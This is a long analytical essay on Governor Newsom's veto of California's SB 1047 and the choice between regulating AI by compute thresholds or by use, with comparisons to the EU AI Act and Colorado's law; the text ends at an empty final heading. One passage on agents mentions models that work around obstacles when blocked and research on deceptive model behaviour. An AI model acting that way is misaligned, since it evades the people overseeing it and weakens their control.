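# Newsom's argument against the model-size thresholds in California's SB 1047

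## What SB 1047 covered and what the veto message said

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill used thresholds to determine which models it covered, based on the amount of computing used to train a model and what that computing cost. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that these thresholds would leave out smaller models that may be just as dangerous and would burden even the simplest uses of large ones. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) that the governor was criticizing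 the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

### Models, systems and training compute

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by running the models over huge amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip made for AI work, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26, the figure in the bill. Lawmakers became interested in training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Compute therefore serves as a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure.

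SB 1047 applied its threshold to AI models, but Newsom's objections are mostly about AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. People seldom use a model outside a system, and the same model can be part of both a homework helper and hospital software. Where the model ends is partly a matter of convention, and Heim and Koessler note that regulators have no shared boundary. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes counting the weights as part of the model, but not the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot or any database the chatbot searches.

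The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "fine-tuning" to mean adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Heim and Koessler estimate that this usually takes about 1 percent of the original training compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so anyone can fine-tune it without permission.

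### The covered model

The bill's main duties fell on the developers of "covered models". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model counted as one only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers estimated this cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the operations threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models then in existence had used roughly a tenth of that number of operations.

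A company that fine-tuned a covered model also became the responsible developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That amount of computation is 30 percent of the main threshold and far more than fine-tuning normally uses. The Assembly committee was uneasy about how much fine-tuning a company could do before becoming responsible. It cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee converted this to about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training. A copy with less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative" and remained the original developer's responsibility. Read literally, though, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost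 more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting error.

Neither route covered a model that started small and stayed small. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The text that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in spring 2024 included an alternative test, which a model could meet without reaching the 10^26 figure. The sponsors' website, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the bill as also covering "other models with similar capabilities". The alternative test would have partly met Newsom's first objection, but the Legislature removed it before the bill reached him.

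SB 1047 would have required a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to update the compute thresholds for initial training and fine-tuning every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider, among other things, how much computing had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, according to the bill text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

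Because of this limit, no regulation could have extended the bill to a model that cost less than $100 million to train. Suppose the agency had learned in 2027 that a model trained for $20 million could help someone build a biological weapon. It could have cut the compute figure to 10^25, or to 10^20, and the model would still have been exempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that new legislation might be needed if 10^26 operations ever came to cost less than the floor.

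### What $100 million buys

Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called "rather optimistic". At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have met the bill's compute threshold but not its cost threshold, and the bill would not have covered it. The effective threshold is the larger of the compute figure in the bill and the amount of computing that $100 million buys.

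The second quantity rises as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the floor corresponds to 1.43 × 10^26 × 2^(*t*/2.1) operations after *t* years. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives a newer figure of 49 percent growth a year since 2023. Epoch AI calculates that rate in constant dollars, which is appropriate here because the bill indexed its floor to inflation. Applying both rates to the 2024 estimate gives the following.

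| Year | Operations the floor buys, doubling every 2.1 years (Heim and Koessler) | Operations the floor buys, growing 49% a year (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 10.5 × 10^26 |

On these trends, a model would have needed five to seven times as much training compute in 2029 as in 2024 to come under the law, even though no one had decided to raise the threshold. For fine-tuning, the compute threshold was the stricter test at first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at the same price, but the $10 million minimum would have become the stricter test in a little over two years.

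The table's projection is too smooth, however. It uses Epoch AI's series, which tracks what buyers pay for chips, while the bill used what cloud companies charge to rent them. Rental prices have recently risen, contrary to the projection. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By September a trading platform's figure was $3.28, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs $100 million at about $2.57 an hour. At $3.28 it costs roughly $128 million, so the dollar floor no longer affects which models are covered and the threshold drops back to 10^26. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, and the bill did not specify which chips the average should include. The threshold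 therefore tends to rise over the long run, but a shortage can reverse that for a year or two.

The drift would not have exempted the biggest developers. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold each year, much faster than either column of the table. The drift would have exempted models of a given size, which less wealthy developers can afford to train a few years after the leaders.

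### The duties and the harms

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, add a way to shut down the copies under its control, and publish a safety protocol describing how it would test for danger. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

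"Critical harm" had a narrow meaning. It covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same level of death or damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
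- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A biased hiring tool or a leak of medical records would not normally qualify. A harm was also "critical" only if a covered model or a derivative of one had caused or materially enabled it, so a small model that helped to kill thousands of people would not have caused a critical harm under the bill. In the AGORA text, only the whistleblower section applies to models below the threshold. It protected employees of covered developers who reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, covered or not.

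### Reading the message

Newsom's veto message, a letter to the State Senate, discussed the threshold in three paragraphs. He began that discussion by mentioning threats that could emerge from "the deployment of AI", but the bill's duties started before training. Someone who thinks the danger comes from deployment will naturally want the law to focus on deployment.

Newsom then contrasted regulation based on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" with regulation that evaluates "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His sentence shifts from a model to a system, which are different things to regulate. The two approaches are also less opposed than he suggested, because SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to carry out an evaluation, and those developers then had to evaluate risk, at least the risk of critical harm. A state that wants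 to evaluate actual risks regardless of size still has to decide whose models to look at first, and Newsom did not say how.

In the next paragraph, Newsom warned that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". For that to happen, there would have to be dangerous models that the law didn't cover, and the public would have to believe that the law had dealt with them. Newsom argued for the first claim but gave no support for the second, which is plausible but could be said of almost any safety law that covers only part of a problem.

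His argument for the first is a single forecast: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He gave no example. Small and specialized are also different properties, since a model trained only on biological data is specialized, while a cheap general-purpose chatbot is small but not specialized. Evidence about one may not apply to the other. His claim is also stronger than he needed, because the threshold would miss something if a smaller model were capable of even one of the harms on the list, whether or not it was as dangerous as the largest models.

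After a dash, the same sentence continues with "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. Read literally, this means that the emergence of dangerous small models could curtail innovation, which Newsom is very unlikely to have meant. He may have meant that SB 1047 itself would curtail innovation, which would be a complaint about the burden on large developers misplaced in a sentence about small models. Or he may have meant that extending the law to small models would curtail it, which would be a warning against the obvious remedy for his own complaint. The reading about SB 1047 itself seems likelier, because he ended the letter by warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". But the text does not settle the question, so it would be a mistake to rely much on the clause.

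The third paragraph of the veto message begins, "Adaptability is critical". Newsom did not mention that the bill provided for adaptation by letting the agency reset the compute figures. He also did not mention the fixed dollar floor, which was his best evidence that this provision would fall short.

Newsom then said the bill ignored three factors, which he did not define: whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", whether it "involves critical decision-making", and whether it uses sensitive data. He was right that none of the three affected whether a model was covered. The criticism is less fair to the bill as a whole, because its definition of critical harm included attacks on critical infrastructure, and developers had to test for them. The factors resemble those in laws that regulate AI by its use. Foley & Lardner had already contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado's bill, which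 went by business sector or application. Fortune (2024) reported that the governor wanted a future bill to focus only on high-risk deployments, but he did not say this in the letter. He faulted SB 1047 for leaving the factors out, and a law could include them while keeping a size threshold.

Newsom's argument ends with the claim that SB 1047 "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", provided that "a large system deploys it". He means that the bill's duties would have applied to a big enough model even when someone used it to tidy up an email. He does not address there whether those duties would have required anything of the person with the email or the company selling the email tool.

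The governor's staff seem to have thought the point about the three factors and basic functions was the stronger one. The same-day press release from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), quotes those lines to explain the veto and doesn't mention small models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* led with the false sense of security and tied it to the bill's omission of small models.

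Newsom did not oppose regulating catastrophic risk. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI capabilities are heading, and on the day of the veto he named three academics and policy experts to help lead that work.

Newsom makes two complaints about the threshold, and each has to be judged on different evidence. The *small-model complaint* is that the threshold misses models it should cover. Whether it does depends on what models below the threshold can do. The *basic-functions complaint* is that the threshold covers harmless uses because the model behind them is large. The strength of this complaint depends on what the bill's duties would actually have required when a large model did something trivial.

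## The case for regulating AI by where it is used

Both of Newsom's complaints depend on the view that an AI model's danger comes mainly from what people build with it and where they use it. If that is true, training compute is a poor basis for a law. Newsom stated this view but did not defend it. Others had worked it out more carefully than the veto message does, so it is fairer to judge their version.

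### Computer chips in 1984

The day after the veto, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Wiener should have regulated systems instead of models. In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), Lee asks readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 worried about computer chips. The legislator correctly foresees that terrorists could use chips to set off bombs remotely, that voyeurs could hide tiny digital cameras in locker rooms, and that chips may one day make spam and hacking possible. The legislator therefore proposes that Intel and Motorola test every new chip and certify that they have taken reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is the standard in SB 1047.

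Lee argues that the chipmakers would have nothing useful to test, because the same image sensor can go into an ordinary phone or a spy camera, and examining the sensor won't show which. He thinks the same is true of AI models, because consumers only meet them inside a finished product such as a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car. To judge whether the product is safe, a regulator has to ask whether it can act in the physical world, who the customers are, and whether a human checks its decisions. One general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, so Lee considers it unreasonable to expect the model's developer to anticipate and prevent every harmful use.

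Lee says that the choice between regulating models and regulating systems is separate from how much to regulate, and he concedes that rules for systems could easily turn out stricter. He wants legislators to ask focused questions, such as whether hiring software discriminates or whether apps that make fake nude images should be legal, because he finds the question of whether a model is dangerous too vague to answer. That criticism is a little unfair to SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable one of four kinds of critical harm, which is hard to determine but not especially vague.

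Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, defended Newsom with a similar comparison, writing that holding model developers liable for misuse would be like penalizing carmakers for accidents. Cars are an awkward example for his argument because governments regulate carmakers, through crash standards and recalls, as well as drivers.

### What the developer cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more detailed argument in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that a developer cannot build safety into a model because the model lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

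Someone might ask a language model for an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that they should open the attached file. Offices routinely send such emails. This one is an attack if the attachment contains malware, but the model has no access to the attachment. A developer who wanted to be certain that the model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

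Narayanan and Kapoor think biological weapons follow the same pattern. They say information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard part is the practical work of obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. An AI model might help with that work, but most of the questions involved are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy on social media 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

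If they are right, safeguards inside a model will both miss real attacks and block innocent requests. They recommend putting most defences where attackers use a model's outputs. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. They also say policymakers seem to have settled on the compute threshold of 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

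This argument seems better than the chip analogy because it identifies the missing information, so a reader can check in each case whether it really is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other kinds of failure. They also make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

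They also think testing models is useful. They want red teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system to learn what it can do, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, since a developer has little reason to look for a dangerous ability that it can't remove. SB 1047's pre-release assessments and annual outside audits were similar, though not identical. Whoever runs an early-warning programme also has to decide which models to test first, so someone could accept nearly all of the essay and still want a law that picks out the most capable models for testing. The essay is a stronger argument against the bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to prevent the harm.

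In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That is surely right, but it leaves open where the measures against catastrophic misuse belong, which is the question that matters for SB 1047.

### The power grid and the help desk

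Wall Street Journal reporters illustrated Newsom's view in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. They pointed out that some small models help make critical decisions about power grids or medical records, while some large ones do low-risk work like customer service. On this view, SB 1047 would have covered a large customer service model but not a small, riskier one that helps run a power grid.

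The contrast accurately describes what the models are doing, but it mixes different sizes of harm. A faulty model in a hospital's records office could seriously harm patients, but SB 1047 was not about that kind of harm. Nor was it about the harms that other opponents of the bill had in mind. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren wanted AI rules to address demonstrated harms like deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination. For those harms, the setting plainly matters more than the size of the model. The grid is the better example against the bill, because a failure there could kill many people.

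The customer-service example is weak for a different reason. It describes only one use of a large model, which may also be available to millions of other people who can ask it for other things.

### Users who ignore the rules

Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, based his objection on this point. He argued that a sufficiently general model can quickly be turned to any function, and that once it is public, people will use it for whatever it can do. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses all control of the model and cannot take them back. In his view, a rule that forbids certain uses will not deter terrorists, hackers or rival governments. He also thinks the danger begins when a company creates a highly capable model, and that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone could enforce a rule about uses.

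He also turned Newsom's complaint about basic functions against laws that regulate AI by function. He argued that such laws inherently burden even basic functions, while SB 1047 restricted none.

One reply is that rules don't have to bind the attacker. Email scanners, for example, work without the phisher's cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. They think this is technically much easier than making the model refuse, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model usually has to judge a single request. Monitoring helps only when the attacker uses someone else's servers, not when they run an open-weight model on their own machine, so Narayanan and Kapoor list it as a possible advantage of closed models.

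A second reply is that rules for developers also fail to stop the same people. Lee points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot prevent others from fine-tuning away the guardrails, so the only reliable precaution is not to publish. He can easily imagine Meta's lawyers deciding that the company should not publish its largest models if Newsom had signed the bill, and he reports that the prospect of losing such models was a major motive for the technologists who campaigned against it. But this reply also supports much of Mowshowitz's argument, because it means that the developer's decision to publish is the last point at which anybody controls the model.

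The strength of these arguments depends on what an attacker lacks. A reader who commented on Lee's article suggested that if AI might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments should regulate its components more like fissile material than like chips. Governments control fissile material at the source, even though it has peaceful uses, because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Narayanan and Kapoor say the hard part of a biological weapon is laboratory skill and materials, which implies that it is not the AI model. If a model could supply most of the skill, their argument would be much weaker, however little information the model had about its user's intentions. Whether a model can do that may change from one year to the next.

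This defence is also an odd one to make on Newsom's behalf, because email filters and controls on laboratory supplies may be excellent policy but are not rules about high-risk deployments of AI. None of the three factors he accused the bill of ignoring would lead a legislator to adopt either measure.

### A model that acts by itself

Lee's analogy works because a chip does nothing until an engineer builds it into a device, and the device's design determines what the chip will do. Many AI products are now agents, in which a model pursues a goal and plans its own steps, as no chip did in 1984. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes agents by their ability to call on software tools without being told to, plan several steps ahead, interact with their environment and adapt as they go.

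Two agents with identical tools and instructions can behave differently because their developers trained the underlying models differently. When blocked, one might stop and ask for help while the other looks for a way around. Such a tendency carries over into every product that uses the model. Bailey, though he supports the veto, mentions research suggesting that models can engage in "worrisome deceptive behavior". The developer is much better placed to find such behaviour than a firm that licenses the model for its help desk.

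Agents also weaken the argument about missing information. In the phishing example, the model writes the email and a person supplies the malware. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an attack that AI might one day carry out from start to finish, by scanning social media profiles, writing the email, taking over an account, stealing data and hiding the traces. A model that did all of that would have plenty of evidence of what the email is for. The attacker could split the work across separate sessions so that each request looks innocent, but would then have to do more of the coordination by hand.

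On the other hand, an agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow, which are part of the system around the model. A badly behaved model with no internet access, passwords or money is not much of a threat. Lee's questions about physical action and human oversight matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* supports him. It argues that controlling agents takes technical infrastructure such as automated logging and anomaly detection, and criticizes the EU's AI law for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention and for assuming that an agent is easy to stop.

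So the analogy still supports regulating systems, but it no longer justifies exempting the model from regulation, at least where the worry is what the model itself will do.

### When everything is high stakes

Dean Ball was glad that Newsom had vetoed the bill, but he had a different objection to regulating AI by use. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he warned that rules for "high stakes" uses would spread across most of the economy, because American policymakers tend to call practically everything valuable high stakes. His example is "critical infrastructure", which sounds like a small part of infrastructure but in practice also includes financial services, casinos and ballparks.

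The burden would fall on deployers, the businesses and other organizations that use AI. Ball expected them to accumulate disclosure forms and impact assessments, whether or not the paperwork did any good. He asks readers to imagine having to explain to the government, each time they try something new with a computer, that it has no adverse effect on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. According to Ball, anyone seeking a contract with the State of California already faces a similar requirement, because an executive order from Newsom makes them document all their uses of generative AI.

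Mowshowitz agreed, and thought that small businesses that had cheered the veto would regret it. SB 1047's cost thresholds would have exempted them, but a law that regulates uses has no such exemption built in. He also expected such a law to be stricter, since many AI bills require a company to prevent an outcome outright, while SB 1047 required reasonable care.

Legislators can limit the burden by defining high-risk uses narrowly and keeping the duties light, and the required paperwork may help someone whom software has just refused a loan. But a narrower definition makes it harder to answer Mowshowitz's complaint that rules about uses miss the catastrophic cases. Two legislatures had passed use-based laws by the time of the veto, and both have since reconsidered them.

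### The EU's high-risk tier

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices to uses the Act leaves alone. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as the AI in a surgical robot, or if its purpose is on a list that includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and protecting critical infrastructure. This part of the Act looks much like what Newsom described, and model size plays no role in it. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and presumes that those trained with more than a set amount of compute pose systemic risk.

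As of early December 2026, no company has had to comply with the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Companies were meant to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first relevant standard appeared only in October 2026, and most are still unfinished. The Commission was also due to give companies guidance on which systems are high-risk by February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until May, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

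In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU enacted it in July 2026. The duties for the listed uses will now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected" and attributes it to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead blames the content of the rules. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

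Ball can claim some support from this, especially from the new definition of "safety components". According to the amending law's preamble, the original definition was so unclear that it risked extending the high-risk label further than the risks justified, which is the kind of expansion Ball predicted. The EU responded by narrowing the definition. A system must now have a safety function as its intended purpose, and the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) determines that purpose. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count.

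The power grid shows what the narrowing costs. The Commission has published examples of infrastructure tools that are and are not high-risk, in European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. Several concern electricity:

| What the AI tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
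| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No |
| Forecasts imbalances, where a bad forecast could disrupt the power supply | No |
| Watches the grid's communication networks for intruders and malware | No |

The first two are hard to distinguish clearly. The Commission grants that the forecasting tool's errors could affect grid stability, but excludes the tool because it sees no direct link between the tool and the harm. So a law based on use would also miss some of the small grid models in the Wall Street Journal's contrast. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway".

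Even so, the infrastructure duties are the part of the high-risk tier closest to what SB 1047 defined as a critical harm. The Act explains, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, that a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale". If an AI safety component malfunctioned and a city lost its water or power, the damage might be about as serious as the harms on California's list. The Act also requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems, which could make such a component harder to attack.

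But the duties protect against the failure of one component. They do not cover an attacker who uses another AI model to break into the grid, which is the case SB 1047 described. A chatbot or coding assistant is not a safety component, and under the Commission's draft guidance, foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). For multi-purpose tools like ChatGPT, the user's choice determines the purpose, and a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations (DLA Piper, 2026). Helping to make a biological weapon is not on the list of high-risk uses. If it were, the compliance duties might fall on the person making the weapon, which is roughly Mowshowitz's objection.

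The Act applies to agents, but they fit this scheme badly. The European Commission says the Act's existing rules for systems and models cover agents, and that high-risk duties apply only if an agent meets the high-risk tests. The Commission's draft guidance would treat several linked agents as a single system if their outputs feed into the same decision. That is sensible for a group of agents that screens job applicants, but an agent that can do most of what a person can do at a computer has no single purpose to classify.

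The EU has gone further in one area. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also general ones if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The amending law's examples of such steps include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which are done to the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed non-consensual images as an exception to their argument, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make their models refuse all nudity. The ban defines the harm by what people do with AI, but it also makes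 the provider answerable for foreseeable misuse. A legislator could write a similar rule for biological weapons, and the resulting duty of care would resemble the one in SB 1047.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. It was one of the first broad state laws on AI, and it applied to "high-risk" systems of any size. It would have required developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for instance when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

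Colorado's law never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, it was to start in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. By then the law also faced a challenge in federal court. Critics had objected from the start to its breadth, its uncertain requirements and the burden on Colorado businesses that adopt AI, according to Byte Back (2026). Ball had predicted something close to this for laws of this type, though critics got this one repealed before it imposed much of a burden.

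The replacement is narrower. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it drops the duty to prevent discrimination and covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or access to government services. 葉 (2026) summarizes the duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A deployer has to tell people beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and they can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Developers have to tell deployers what their technology is for and what its known limits are. Calculators, databases and antivirus software are exempt, so Colorado does not require paperwork for every use of a computer, which Ball had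 feared.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The state is still writing the detailed rules, including what counts as "materially" influencing a decision. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the draft rules go beyond the statute and that the state has published no estimate of their cost. He asks for at least twelve months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two allies have asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's own regulations on automated decisions begin on the same day. California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047, will therefore soon have rules based partly on use as well.

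It is too early to tell how well such laws work. Companies have spent money preparing for them, but neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's have applied to anyone yet. Colorado's duties, old and new, concern decisions about individuals, and none of them would address the critical harms in SB 1047. For example, notifying a rejected job applicant would not prevent a cyberattack. Health care is on Colorado's list because software might wrongly deny someone treatment, which could kill that person, but SB 1047 was concerned with mass casualties.

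## The case for a compute and cost threshold

Rules about how AI is used do little to identify the few models that might help someone kill thousands of people. The search under SB 1047 started with the models that took the most computing to train. Heim and Koessler, whose paper appeared shortly before the veto, give the most careful defence of starting there. They think compute is a poor measure of danger but good enough for choosing which models to examine, and that regulators have nothing better for that purpose.

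### Why compute is convenient

Heim and Koessler base their case on six features of training compute. The most important and most disputed is that compute tracks risk, and the other five are practical.

Compute is easy to measure. A developer can work it out from the model's design or from records of chip use. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over SB 1047's threshold. The calculation has no official standard, but Heim and Koessler don't think this matters much, because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, far more than the small differences between methods. That reasoning works for the industry as a whole, but less well for a company whose model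 comes out at 0.95 × 10^26 by one method and 1.05 × 10^26 by another.

Developers also know the figure before training starts, because they have to work out how long they will need tens of thousands of chips before reserving them. SB 1047 depended on this because it would have required developers to protect a model from theft before they began training it, and a test that only works on a finished model cannot trigger that duty. Newsom's three factors could not trigger it either, since a company planning a general-purpose model does not yet know whether a hospital, for example, will use it. Heim and Koessler say that it often makes no sense to consider applications at that stage.

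For a given design and training method, training with less compute produces a weaker model. The obvious way to escape a compute threshold is therefore to build a less capable model, which is roughly what the law is meant to encourage. A test score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can make a model do badly on a particular test without making it less capable at anything else. Heim and Koessler admit that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, but they regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, a distinction the public may not care about.

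This feature has held up less well than the others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways, identified by earlier researchers, to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, is another problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that regulators typically count the compute that went into the small model but not the compute that went into the large one.

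Outsiders can, in principle, check the figure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, so they could confirm roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes, including the EU's, rely on the numbers developers report, with no independent technical check. SB 1047 would have gone a little further. Under the text in AGORA, anyone who rented out enough computing to train a covered model would have had to establish who the customer was, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and keep records for seven years that the Attorney General could ask to see. Those rules concerned customers, so they would have revealed little about a developer that trained on its own chips.

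Finally, compute reflects a developer's resources, because the cost of a training run rises roughly in line with its compute. A high threshold therefore spares startups and universities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same point in terms of workload, noting that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and that each does so once or twice a year.

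This advantage fades if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 depending on investment. SB 1047's rising dollar floor would have kept many of these models out of the law. That is a defect if the models are dangerous, but it protects the smaller companies that train them. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator may want to raise a threshold for this reason, but they say that society then takes on more risk.

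### From compute to risk

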